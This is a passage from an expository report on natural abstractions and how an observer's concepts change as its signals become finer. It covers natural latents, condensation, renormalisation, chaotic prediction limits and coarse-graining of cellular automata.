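
When refinement does hold, Blackwell's theorem implies that the finer summary is at least as useful as the coarser one for every goal, not just for predicting Y. Charvin and colleagues give the example of animal sensors that evolution has tuned to detect whether food is edible. If the finer of two such sensors refines the other, it will serve the animal at least as well for any other task that depends on the same surroundings.

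The best summary can also change while the observer's capacity and target stay the same. *Mutual Information Constrained Chernoff Bottleneck* (2026) considers an observer that has to decide between two possibilities after seeing many samples, with a fixed limit on the information it keeps from each. The ordinary bottleneck gives the best summary for predicting from a single sample, but as samples accumulate, a summary chosen for how quickly it reduces errors does better. In one test, the ordinary bottleneck made fewer errors only while the error rate was about 20% or higher. Below that, the alternative needed 18–25% fewer samples to reach the same error rate.

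An observer with more capacity may therefore add an abstraction (as in the Gaussian case), split one (as when halves become quarters), or redraw its boundaries (as when halves become thirds). Which of these happens depends largely on the structure of the source, but also on what the observer is trying to get right. The Gaussian case is common, since anything that adds up many small independent influences tends towards a bell curve. But categories such as "tree" or "apple" are more like clumps than like directions in a bell curve, and none of these theorems covers them.

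### How broadly trained networks treat things as similar

The theory so far describes the best possible observer, and a trained neural network may be far from that. In *Bound by Semanticity*, Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2026) studied a related trade-off and checked it on real networks. A network that treats many things as similar can generalise from one to another, but it has more trouble telling them apart. They call the distance beyond which a network registers no similarity its "resolution". We will call it the similarity radius, because it is different from signal resolution.

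Their simplest model treats two things as fully similar if they are within the radius and as completely dissimilar otherwise. Let *b* be the average share of all possible items that lie within the radius of a given item. In a generalisation test, the model sees two items and has to choose which is closer to a third. It chooses correctly if exactly one of them is within the radius, and otherwise it guesses. In an identification test, the third item is a copy of one of the first two, and the model has to guess only if the other one is also within the radius. If items are spread evenly, the chances of success are

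generalisation = ½ + *b* − *b*², and identification = 1 − *b*/2.

With a tiny radius, identification is perfect and generalisation is no better than chance. Generalisation is best at *b* = ½, where both are 75% accurate. Beyond that, a wider radius makes both worse. Identification accuracy also falls as the number of items to choose from, *n*, increases, eventually in proportion to 1/*n*. At *b* = ½, it drops from 75% with two items to about 20% with ten.

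The closest match with the theory came from a toy network with 50 inputs and 10 hidden units, which Nurisso and colleagues trained to judge which items were closer together on a circle. At first the network improved at both identification and generalisation. Then its similarity radius began to shrink, and identification kept improving while generalisation declined. The simple formulas matched this only roughly, because the network had learned a similarity that fades gradually with distance. After seeing this, Nurisso and colleagues derived new formulas for gradual fading, whose curve runs close to the network's path on their plot. They report no numerical measure of fit, and a formula derived after seeing the result is a weaker test than a prediction made in advance.

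They also trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on photographs of 200 bird species, varying how much weight training gave to identifying the species and how much to judging how closely species are related by evolution. With the similarity threshold in a middle range, more weight on relatedness improved generalisation by up to 25% and typically reduced identification by 10–20%. In a narrow band of thresholds, moderate weights improved both compared with training on identification alone. The theory allows this, because narrowing a network's radius can improve both when the radius is too wide.

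The evidence from larger models is less direct. Three small language models, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, answered questions about which of two people was born closer to a given year. They became less reliable when the year was far from both births, which is consistent with a similarity radius of about 70–80 years. But when they had to identify the person born in a given year from a list of up to 100, their accuracy fell more slowly than a wide radius would imply. Two models that handle both images and text did worse at finding the shape nearest to a mark when the mark was far from all the shapes. In a colour-matching test, the theoretical curve fitted their identification scores only when *b* was chosen separately for each model. Nurisso and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown the trade-off itself only in the toy network and the bird network.

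Only the toy network was tested at different capacities. With more hidden units, its items interfered less with one another and it reached higher identification scores. In the circle experiment, the network's similarity radius shrank during training although the number of hidden units stayed the same, so learning alone can change how finely a network distinguishes inputs.

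## Natural latents: what is proved about observers who see more finely

Compression theory shows that a better summary can lose a little of what a worse one contained. Wentworth and Lorell instead ask which summaries an observer must keep if it fully explains how the parts of its world depend on each other. Their theorems compare observers who receive the same signal, but one further step extends the main result to an observer whose senses improve.

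### Mediation and redundancy

Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ in an observer's model of them. Λ *mediates* between the parts if they are independent once you know Λ:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ).

For example, once you know the bias of a die, early rolls don't help you predict later ones. If Λ mediates imperfectly, its *mediation error* is the information the parts still share once you know Λ, written I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).

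Λ is *redundant* if you can work it out from either part alone, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle, which you can tell from any small patch of a picture of it. The *redundancy error* for a part is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after you see that part, H(Λ | X₁) or H(Λ | X₂).

Each condition is easy to meet on its own. X₁ itself mediates, because someone who knows X₁ has nothing more to learn about it from X₂. A constant is redundant, because it carries no information. A natural latent has to meet both, so it contains everything the parts share and nothing that only one of them has.

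An exact natural latent exists only when the parts obey some fixed constraint and are otherwise independent. Two copies of the same newspaper, each with its own random coffee stains, meet this condition, and the printed text is their natural latent. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects redundancy and mediation to two older measures of common information, one from Gács and Körner and one from Wyner. An exact natural latent requires the two measures to agree, and for almost all distributions they don't. They disagree for every joint Gaussian distribution with an imperfect correlation, so even the Gaussian problems whose bottleneck summaries always nest have no exact natural latents. According to *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), one percent noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent. The theorems would therefore be of little use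 if they didn't tolerate error.

### Any mediator determines any redundant latent

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that if M mediates between the parts and R is redundant over them, then M determines R.

When both conditions hold exactly, the proof is short. For any fixed value of M, the parts are independent, so anything you compute from X₁ is independent of anything you compute from X₂. But you can compute R from either one, so R must be independent of itself, which is possible only if R is constant for that value of M. Each value of M therefore determines a single value of R.

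Wentworth and Lorell derive the bound for the approximate version by manipulating diagrams of which variables depend on which, but it also follows from the ordinary rules for entropy. Let *m* be the mediation error of M, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ the redundancy errors of R for the two parts.

1. The uncertainty about R given M consists of what X₁ cannot resolve and what it can: H(R|M) = H(R|X₁,M) + I(R;X₁|M). The first term is at most *r*₁, because knowing M as well as X₁ cannot increase the uncertainty about R.
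2. X₁ shares at least as much with R and X₂ together as with R alone, so I(R;X₁|M) ≤ I(X₂;X₁|M) + I(R;X₁|X₂,M). The first term on the right is *m*.
3. X₁ cannot reveal more about R than is left to know, so the last term is at most H(R|X₂,M), which is at most *r*₂.

Adding these up gives

H(R|M) ≤ *m* + *r*₁ + *r*₂.

Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. At the start, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The flips are independent once the bias is known, so the bias mediates perfectly. The median is almost redundant, because both batches usually give the same one. The exceptions come mainly from coins within about 0.03 of fair, which make up roughly 6% of the possibilities. After seeing the second batch, Carol has on average 0.058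 bits of uncertainty left about the median of the first.

The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the median. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

A natural latent is redundant, so by the theorem every mediator determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator. It is also a mediator, so it determines every redundant latent, which makes it the largest redundant latent. Two latents that are natural over the same parts therefore determine each other.

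### When translation is guaranteed

The second theorem is about two observers, Alice and Bob, who may explain the same observations in different terms. It makes three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to everything that could happen in X₁ and X₂.
- They divide what they see into the same two parts.
- Each observer's latent mediates fully between those parts.

Alice and Bob can disagree about the rest of the world. Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of whatever latent Bob uses if and only if hers is natural.

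One direction follows from the first theorem, since Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is redundant. For the other direction, X₁ and X₂ are each mediators, so Bob could use either as his latent. If Alice's latent has to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to compute it from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is what redundancy means. No weaker condition could therefore guarantee that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's.

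Wentworth and Lorell apply this to scientific theories. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and a new one introduces latents that explain all the interactions between those parts, any natural latent in the old theory is a function of the latents in the new one. In the online discussion of their paper, a reader similarly concluded that if a superintelligence isn't much better than humans at modelling some part of reality, there should be an approximate mapping from its latents for that part to ours. The person who replied agreed, but warned that the theorems don't always hold when the two observers' predictions are only approximately the same.

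The guarantee also covers only the information in Bob's latent, not the difficulty of translating it into Alice's. If Bob's latent is an encrypted copy of X₁, it still mediates and determines Alice's latent, but working out Alice's latent from it could take an impractical amount of computation.

### What a sharper signal does

In the paper, Wentworth and Lorell don't say what happens when one observer's signal is finer than the other's. The answer given here is this report's own deduction from their first theorem.

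Suppose new sensors replace X₁ and X₂ with more detailed signals, Y₁ and Y₂. Each new signal contains everything in the old one, so Y₁ determines X₁ and Y₂ determines X₂. Let R be a natural latent of the old signals.

R is still redundant, because anyone who can compute it from X₁ can compute it from Y₁ by first discarding the extra detail. The redundancy errors cannot increase.

Mediation carries over in the opposite direction, from fine to coarse. If Y₁ and Y₂ are independent given M, then anything computed from Y₁ alone is also independent, given M, of anything computed from Y₂ alone. This includes X₁ and X₂, so a full mediator of the new signals is also a full mediator of the old ones.

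The first theorem now applies to M and R, so M determines R. The sharper observer can still read off the old natural latent from whatever latents it uses to explain its finer signal, as long as that explanation is complete. If the explanation is nearly complete, the bound is the same as before, with *m* now measured on the finer signals. Errors don't build up over a series of sensor upgrades, because we can compare the latest mediator directly with the original parts.

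If the finer signals also have a natural latent, that latent mediates between them and so determines the old natural latent. In the terms used for the numbers 0 to 11, the new latent is either identical to the old one or a refinement of it. It can be orthogonal to the old one only if the old one is a constant.

However, the old latent R may stop being natural. The coarse parts are independent given R, but the finer parts may have more in common than R explains.

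Each new signal also has to refine the corresponding old one. Suppose both old parts showed the same bit, Y₁ is a random bit, and Y₂ equals Y₁ if the old bit was 0 and differs from it if the old bit was 1. Together, the new signals reveal the old bit. But if the old bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, Y₁ and Y₂ are independent of each other, so a constant mediates between them, and a constant carries no information about the old bit. An observer can therefore lose its old concept when information that each part used to carry separately is spread across the parts, even though the overall signal is strictly finer.

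### An example with two bits

Suppose a coarse sensor shows one fair random bit, which is the same in both parts. That bit is an exact natural latent. A finer sensor also shows a second bit in each part. The second bit in part 1 is random, and part 2 has a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time.

| Candidate latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error, part 1 | Redundancy error, part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
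| First bit | 0.53 bits | 0 | 0 |
| First bit and part 1's second bit | 0 | 0 | 0.47 bits |
| First bit and part 2's second bit | 0 | 0.47 bits | 0 |
| Part 1's second bit only | 1 bit | 0 | 0.47 bits |

The first bit survives, since it can still be read from either part and every full mediator determines it. But it no longer explains everything the parts share, because 0.53 bits of dependence remain once the first bit is known. This is the information that each part's second bit gives about the other's.

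No exact natural latent covers both bits. An exact redundant latent has to take the same value whichever part we compute it from. Since the second bits can match or differ, the latent can't depend on them. It can contain only the first bit, which doesn't mediate.

Two observers with the finer sensor can therefore both explain their signals completely without having quite the same concepts. If Alice stores the second bit from part 1 and Bob stores the one from part 2, they agree perfectly about the first bit, but each has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other's second bit, the most the theorem allows. Both summaries refine the coarse observer's concept, but they only partly overlap with each other.

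How far they differ depends on the noise. If the copy is wrong 1% of the time, the disagreement falls to 0.08 bits. More detail can also reduce the disagreement. Suppose the second bit is hidden and each part contains nine records of it, each independently wrong 10% of the time. Nine records leave only about 0.005 bits of uncertainty about the hidden bit, and the two sets of records are independent once you know it. The first bit and the hidden bit together are then very close to a natural latent. So a finer signal can stop an old natural latent from explaining everything the parts share, but it can also create a new natural latent that includes the old one.

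Wentworth and Lorell use grouping in a similar way for a die rolled 1,000 times. One roll gives little information about the die's bias, but the first 500 rolls and the last 500 each give almost the same estimate of it. The bias is therefore a much better natural latent when the parts are the two halves than when they are single rolls.

### When the predictions are only almost the same

Observers who learn from different evidence rarely end up with identical predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample showing that two observers can make nearly the same predictions without having nearly the same natural latents.

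Imagine a channel that takes an input X₁ of a million random bits and produces an output X₂ of a million bits. In a distribution called P₀, the channel works and the output equals the input. In another, Q₀, the channel is broken and the output is random. The two observers each give a tiny probability to the other's view:

P = (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) P₀ + 2⁻⁵⁰ Q₀, and Q = (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) Q₀ + 2⁻⁵⁰ P₀.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between P and Q is about 50 bits in either direction, which is very little for a system of this size. For the observer who uses P, the input itself, which contains a million bits of information, is a natural latent with an error of about a billionth of a bit. For the observer who uses Q, a constant, which contains no information, is a natural latent with an equally small error.

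The example works at any scale. For a channel of *N* bits and a mixing probability of 2⁻ᴹ, the errors are about *N*/2ᴹ bits, the divergence is about *M* bits and the latents differ by *N* bits. If *M* and *N* are large and 2ᴹ is much larger than *N*, the latents can be almost perfectly natural but differ by exponentially more than the divergence. So no bound based on the divergence alone can guarantee that natural latents are similar.

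An observer who starts with Q and sees the first 50 output bits match the input should think the channel is about equally likely to work or not. After 60 matching bits, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that it works, so seeing 60 bits out of a million has changed the observer's latent from an empty one to one that contains the whole message.

Readers of the post questioned whether this is a fault. One pointed out that a short paper with a decisive experiment can rightly change how neuroscientists model the brain, so a small update should sometimes change concepts a lot. The same reader suggested that a realistic agent would keep separate models for a working channel and a broken one, instead of forming one latent for the mixture. There is also little reason to think that two ordinary training sets differ the way P and Q do. These are good reasons to doubt that the example is typical, but they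 don't restore the general guarantee.

The post offers a partial repair, which is to build latents by resampling. For each part, we draw a fresh value from its distribution given the other part, and these fresh values make up the latent. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* describes this latent as "competitively optimal", meaning that there is a limit to how much worse it can be than the best natural latent, so if resampling gives a bad latent, no very good one exists.

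Under P, the resampled latent nearly always contains the message. Under Q, it's nearly always noise, but each of its two components has a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of containing a real copy of the input or output. The two latents still differ by about a million bits in how much information they carry about the channel. The observers expect different values of the latent, but they now agree, to within about 100 bits on average, on what they would learn from any given value.

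The post later adds a general bound on how far two resampled latents can diverge. It calls this bound mediocre because the bound grows with the number of parts, though this matters less with only two or three parts.

A resampled latent also satisfies only a looser form of redundancy, which requires each part to give as much information about the latent as all the parts together do. The strict redundancy error can be very large because nobody can recover the latent's random noise from one part. In the exact case, if a latent is natural in the looser sense, then a latent that is natural in the strict sense also exists. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that this also holds approximately, then reported a fatal flaw in it. A new proof appeared about a year after the original.

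### Condensation: agreement about a whole system of concepts

Natural latents deal with one shared variable at a time, but any moderately complex observer has many concepts that apply to different parts of the world. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) proves a form of agreement for whole systems of latents.

*Condensation* (Demski 2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Clerks answer visitors' questions from a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The only aim in organizing the notebooks is to reduce the amount of text fetched. If the notebooks on fluids and on populations both explain differential equations, the clerk fetches that material twice for a visitor who asks about both subjects. Moving it to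 a third notebook with both tags means the clerk fetches it only once.

In the theory, the questions stand for the given variables, the notebooks stand for latents, and a notebook's length is its entropy once the clerk has the more general notebooks that go with it. The total length of the notebooks used to answer a set of questions can't be lower than the joint entropy of the answers. A *perfect condensation* reaches this minimum for every set of questions at once.

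Kirchner (2026) gives a small example in *Elementary condensation*. A coin flip decides whether the topic is animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two words from that topic. Storing the words separately takes 2 bits each, so a question about the first two takes 4 bits, although together they contain only 3 bits of information. If the topic has its own notebook, tagged with all three words, then each word needs only 1 more bit, and every possible set of questions takes the minimum number of bits. If the topic is tagged with only the second and third words, some questions again take more bits than the minimum.

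Eisenstat's agreement theorem applies to two observers with perfect condensations of the same variables. For any set of those variables, we can collect all of each observer's latents that bear on every variable in the set, and possibly on others. Each observer's collection determines the other's. An approximate version covers condensations that come close to the minimum.

Gillen and Chiang (2026) show in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* that agreement about natural latents is a special case, in which a single latent bears on all the variables. They also show how to turn an approximate natural latent into an approximate condensation with at most twice the error.

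The assumptions resemble those of the translation theorem. Both observers must use the same variables with the same probabilities, and their latents must be enough to reconstruct every variable. According to Gillen and Chiang, a perfect condensation also requires that we can recover each latent from any single variable it bears on, which is again the redundancy condition.

Demski points out that some distributions have no perfect condensation, or even a nearly perfect one. One example is three random bits that always contain an even number of ones. Any two of the bits are independent, so there is nothing for a shared notebook to contain. But any two determine the third, so storing all three separately takes 3 bits when 2 would do. Demski also notes that the theory leaves out how much computation is needed, and that its rule for fetching notebooks is hard to justify except by the results it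 leads to.

Perfect condensation is too strict for most realistic data, and Eisenstat's later post *Research directions in condensation* looks for weaker conditions that still produce agreement. One requires only that we can recover a latent from a large enough share of the variables it affects. If the sets of variables that different latents affect also differ by enough, each of one observer's latents should match one of the other's. If those sets are too similar, each latent corresponds only to a small group of the other observer's latents.

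The post illustrates the difficulty with a picture of a tree. One latent might describe the tree's overall position and shape, and others might describe its branches. If the tree is much larger than its branches, we can infer its overall shape without looking at any particular branch, and the two kinds of latent stay distinct. But if the scene has structure at every scale in between, no clear point separates describing the tree from describing its branches.

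A random walk, where a point moves one step up or down at each moment, shows what two observers might then have in common. One observer describes the walk by recording the position at the halfway point, then halfway through each half, and so on. The other uses different cutting points. Both describe the walk completely, and although their variables don't match one to one, each variable in one system can be predicted from a few in the other. Observers who see fine detail may therefore be able to translate everything they know into each other's terms, even if they divide it into different concepts.

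Eisenstat wants less artificial examples of data that meet the weaker conditions. There is also little evidence from trained networks. Kirchner used the retrieval cost to compare ways of extracting features from small language models, including GPT-2 small, and found that it ranked them sensibly, but did not test whether two good condensations of the same data contain the same concepts.

### Why memory limits can still change the best summary

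These results are consistent with the grid-world result, in which a fifth signal made observers switch from rows to columns. The theorems about natural latents cover observers that have enough room for a full mediator and whose models use it, whereas the grid observers kept only what helped them choose an action.

In the two-bit example, an observer with too few internal states can lose a natural latent when it switches to a finer sensor. A full mediator of the finer signal has to distinguish the two values of the first bit and needs at least two states for each value to account for the second bits, so it needs at least four states in total. Suppose an observer with only two states upgrades from the coarse sensor to the fine one, and its rewards come to depend only on part 1's second bit. It does best to track that bit and forget the first one. Its new summary is then orthogonal to the old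 one, which was an exact natural latent.

The theorem allows this because the observer's new summary has a mediation error of 1 bit, as the last row of the table shows. The bound therefore allows a loss of up to 1 bit, which is all of the old latent. In general, an observer can lose no more bits of an exact natural latent than the bits of dependence its summary leaves unexplained.

Which bit an observer should keep depends on its goal as well as its memory. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* shows that, for a latent of fixed entropy, both kinds of error are smallest when the total information it shares with the separate parts is largest. The first bit shares 1 bit with each part, for a total of 2. Part 1's second bit shares 1 bit with its own part and 0.53 with the other, for a total of 1.53. An observer with two states that wants to explain how the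 parts are related should therefore keep the first bit, and has a reason to switch only if it has a different goal.

When a natural latent exists, it is the smallest full mediator, so an observer needs only enough memory to hold the latent in order to explain everything the parts share. An observer with more memory still carries the latent as long as it explains all of this. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect systems that predict some observations from others through a narrow channel to represent natural latents often, but they offer this as an intuition and do not prove it. An observer may also have plenty of memory but no reason to explain the parts fully. For example, the grid observer with twenty signals had no use for rows.

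An observer with sharper senses needs more memory to fully explain its signal, because the explanation has to cover every faint dependence in the added detail as well. But the proof uses the mediator only on the old, coarse parts, so an observer that still explains those parts fully keeps the old natural latent, even if it lacks the memory to explain the new detail.

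## Physics and the senses: which variables survive a change of resolution

When an observer's signal becomes finer, an old natural latent stays readable but may no longer explain everything the parts share. Whether it does depends on the system, and physicists know the answer in detail for some systems. The usual example is a gas, where a few numbers such as pressure, volume and temperature summarise the motion of a vast number of molecules.

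### Pressure and the single molecule

In an online exchange with Wentworth, a critic argued that pressure is a natural summary only for observers who care about large-scale patterns. Each pressure value covers a huge number of molecular arrangements. An observer who cares where one particular molecule is would group those arrangements by that molecule's position instead. Since the molecules are interchangeable, knowing the pressure doesn't help locate any one of them, so this observer has no use for it.

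Wentworth answered by considering an observer who can only measure the gas now and wants to know where the molecule will be much later. Because the motion is chaotic, pressure, volume and temperature predict that position as well as any realistic set of measurements would. They connect the earlier state of the gas to the later one, whichever part of the later state the observer cares about. The one exception Wentworth allowed is an observer who wants only the tenth binary digit of the later position. That observer can't do better than a blind guess, so the best summary for that purpose is empty.

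He added that observers' senses determine which states they can tell apart, and that observers can choose what to track only by discarding some of that information.

The critic accepted this and concluded that if the senses determine the candidates, an observer with different senses has different candidates and may have different natural abstractions. Wentworth agreed, but he expects capable observers to outgrow their original senses, as humans did when they built thermal cameras. He also expects many agents to learn widely useful abstractions before they need them, like someone playing a board game who finds out how to win only halfway through. The critic found this reasonable but wanted more quantitative arguments.

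The critic's example still holds for the present moment, because a sensor sharp enough to locate the molecule provides information that the pressure doesn't contain. The remaining question is how long that information stays useful.

### Why sharper measurement buys little time

Another reviewer of Wentworth's work was unimpressed by its mathematics but shared the hope behind it, and gave a clear argument that energy is a natural abstraction. The reviewer's example is predicting the velocity of a particular gas particle in a box after a long time. An observer with near-perfect knowledge of the starting state and enough computing power could calculate it. Anyone with substantially less knowledge or computing power has to use the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each velocity from the average energy per particle.

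Under this distribution, a nitrogen molecule's velocity at room temperature is within about 300 metres per second of zero along any given direction roughly two-thirds of the time. That is a vague prediction, but a superintelligence would have to make the same one. The reviewer argues that a slightly cleverer observer wouldn't find a further quantity, a "double-energy", that predicts better. Once an observer knows the energy, even a large increase in ability doesn't help unless it is enough to simulate every particle.

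The plateau exists because small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. Choose the unit of time so that an error grows by a factor of e, about 2.72, in each unit. An initial error ε then becomes ε·eᵗ after time *t*, and the prediction is worthless once the error reaches 1, the full range of possibilities. This happens at

*t* = ln(1/ε).

The table compares this limit with the limit for a system whose errors grow only in proportion to time.

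| Initial error | Limit with exponential growth | Limit with proportional growth |
|---|---|---|
| One part in a thousand | 6.9 units | 1,000 units |
| One part in a million | 13.8 units | 1,000,000 units |
| One part in a billion | 20.7 units | 1,000,000,000 units |

In the chaotic system, each thousandfold improvement in measurement lets the observer predict the same 6.9 units further ahead. To predict 100 units ahead, the observer would need a precision of about one part in 10⁴³. In ordinary air, a small error in a molecule's position grows by a factor of a few hundred with each collision. By a rough calculation, an observer who knew every position to a trillionth of a molecule's width would lose track of the molecules after about five collisions, in less than a billionth of a second.

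Between 6.9 and 13.8 units, the observer with the sharper, million-to-one instrument can make predictions that the other can't, and its summary refines the other's. After 13.8 units, both have to rely on the energy.

Collisions in a gas pass energy from one molecule to another without changing the total, so a measurement of the total made at the start is still correct much later, when chaos has made almost every other initial measurement useless for prediction. Because the argument depends on chaos, it doesn't cover systems whose errors grow slowly. A planet's position over a few centuries is roughly of this kind, so a better telescope makes predictions of it correspondingly more accurate.

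It also doesn't cover an observer who keeps measuring. Someone who measures particle 57 again every few time units can follow it indefinitely, even with the thousand-to-one instrument, so the particle's position is a useful variable for that observer. But tracking even a small fraction of the molecules in a room this way would take an enormous amount of memory.

### What repeated coarse-graining leaves behind

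*Renormalisation* is a method for finding which variables matter at large scales. A physicist replaces each small group of neighbouring parts with a single summary, rescales the result so that it resembles the original system, and repeats. In each round, some quantities in the description grow, some hold steady, and some shrink. Physicists call the growing ones "relevant" and the shrinking ones "irrelevant".

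A particle that moves by independent random steps shows how this works. If we combine the steps in pairs, the mean and variance of a step double. The skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution of steps is, falls by a factor of √2. The excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy its tails are compared with a bell curve, halves. After ten rounds of pairing, each combined step contains 1,024 original steps and has 1/32 of the original skewness and 1/1,024 of the original excess kurtosis.

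An observer who sees a particle's individual steps can learn the exact shape of their distribution, but predicting where the particle will be after many steps requires only the mean and variance. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) describes the same reduction in a molecular model of random motion, where many microscopic parameters eventually matter only through their effect on the centre and width of a bell curve.

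*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013) measures this collapse by how easily an observer could tell apart two models with slightly different parameters. At long times and large scales, only a few combinations of parameters still make a detectable difference, including the diffusion constant, which sets how fast particles spread. This helps explain why physicists could find good large-scale theories long before they knew the microscopic ones. It also means that observers with different beliefs about the microscopic details can agree about the large scale. However, *Invariance before structure* (2026) points out that compressing a model's parameters is different from compressing a system's states. Because the diffusion constant survives, we can expect observers to agree on it, but we can't infer which facts about the system's present state they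 will keep.

In *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) applied the information bottleneck to the state of a physical system, with an observer who sees one region and has to predict what lies beyond a wide buffer around it. They proved that under strong compression, the best summary depends only on the region's most relevant quantity, in the sense used in renormalisation.

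They checked the result on a small version of the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. The best summary stayed empty until a threshold that closely matched the theory. At that point it began to record the magnetisation, the excess of up magnets over down ones.

The theory gives the threshold as a formula. Wrap the grid around a cylinder, and let *b* be the width of the buffer divided by the cylinder's circumference. For a wide cylinder, the first information stored about the most relevant quantity returns about

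e^(−4πΔ*b*)

bits of prediction per bit stored. Here Δ is the quantity's scaling dimension, which is larger for quantities whose influence fades faster with distance. In the two-dimensional Ising model, Δ is 1/8 for the magnetisation and 1 for the energy, which depends on how many neighbouring magnets agree. With a buffer as wide as the circumference, the return is about 0.21 for the magnetisation. Applied to the energy, the same expression gives about 0.0000035. So an observer who wants to know about distant magnets has an overwhelming reason to record the magnetisation first.

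Gordon and colleagues note that further features enter one at a time, as in the Gaussian case. This supports the claim that natural abstractions form a discrete set. But their explicit solution for the Ising model covers only the area around the first threshold, so it doesn't show that every later summary keeps all the information in the earlier ones.

They also stress that features are relevant only in relation to a task, and they chose the task of predicting what is far away. *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (2021) describes a similar choice in renormalisation, which usually requires the physicist to decide in advance how to order a system's patterns of variation. Wentworth makes the same choice of task when he looks for information that matters at a distance. This choice is reasonable for an observer with long-term goals, but the mathematics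 doesn't require it, and an observer who cares only about neighbouring magnets will keep more detail.

### An exact case

*What is emergence, after all?* (2025) defines a coarse-graining as a many-to-one map that discards most of the detail but leaves a description that can still be used to make predictions. These predictions are approximate in most of physics, but they can be exact in a *cellular automaton*, a row of cells that all change colour at once according to a fixed rule.

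Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, studied the 256 simplest cellular automata, in which each cell is black or white and its next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. They grouped the cells into blocks and looked for a coarse rule that predicts the blocks perfectly. For every starting pattern, running the original rule for several steps and then grouping the cells must give the same result as grouping them first and running the coarse rule for one step.

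One of their examples is rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. A cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Otherwise, it becomes white. We can divide the row into blocks of three cells and call a block solid if all three are black. Three black cells in a row can come only from five in a row one step earlier, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. A block is therefore solid after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks are solid now. The blocks thus follow rule 128, a very simple rule under which solid regions shrink steadily from their edges.

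An observer who sees only solid and non-solid blocks can predict them forever, even though the individual cells look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld also found an exact coarse version of rule 146 that an observer with finer senses could use. It uses blocks of six cells and keeps 62 of the 64 possible block patterns distinct. The patterns it merges differ only in ways that die out after a few steps. An all-black block can't be among them, because only all-black blocks can produce another all-black block. The 62-state description therefore still records whether a block of six is solid, and adds detail about the blocks that aren't.

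The two descriptions discard different kinds of detail. With two states, the observer ignores differences that can spread through the row without limit but never affect which blocks are solid. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that "redundant" is subjective here, because it depends on which aspects of the system we want the coarse description to capture.

Exact prediction doesn't pick out a single abstraction, either. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld report that they often found several valid groupings for the same rule and block size. They also describe an automaton whose cells each hold a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110, which can carry out any computation, and the digits follow rule 128. An observer can track only the digits and predict them exactly and easily, or track only the letters, which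 also gives a self-contained but much more complicated description. If the letters and digits start out independent, neither description carries information about the other. Both could belong to a discrete set of natural abstractions, but an observer able to track only one has to choose between them.

Rule 184, a simple model of traffic, is more like the gas. Each black cell is a car that moves one place to the right if the cell ahead is empty, so the number of cars is conserved, as energy is in a gas. For blocks of two cells, the coarse description only needs to record the number of cars in each block. For larger blocks, Israeli and Goldenfeld found exact descriptions that sometimes separate blocks containing equal numbers of cars but never merge blocks containing different numbers. For blocks of six, their formula gives ten coarse states for the seven possible counts. The number of cars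 can therefore be read from the coarse description at every block size they report.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, used a faster algorithm to search for all coarse-grainings from one of the 256 rules to another, with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, but none for the remaining 16 rules. Whether those rules have coarse versions at larger block sizes is unknown.

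The figure of 240 overstates how common useful abstractions are. Some of these coarse-grainings record only whether a block shows a pattern that the rule can never produce. Rule 110, for example, never produces white-black-white-black-white, so an observer who looks only for that pattern can perfectly predict that it will be absent after the first step, but the prediction is useless.

### Taking a sense away

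*Abstractions are not Natural* generalises from its colour camera example, and suggests that for any abstraction, one could probably build an observer that fails to form it just by giving that observer different senses. Someone who could smell but not see or hear would presumably form different concepts from someone who could see but not smell. Defenders could reply that the hypothesis covers only observers with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, but enough such conditions would bring it close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical abstractions.

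One reader objected that deafblind people can use the same abstractions as everyone else. Some learn to understand speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face, a method called Tadoma. This shows that people can lack a sense and still acquire concepts that others learn through it. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of mind, because deafblind people have human brains and learn from people who already have the concepts.

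Wentworth gave two replies. The first relies on discreteness: even weak observers shouldn't turn out to use a continuous range of abstractions.

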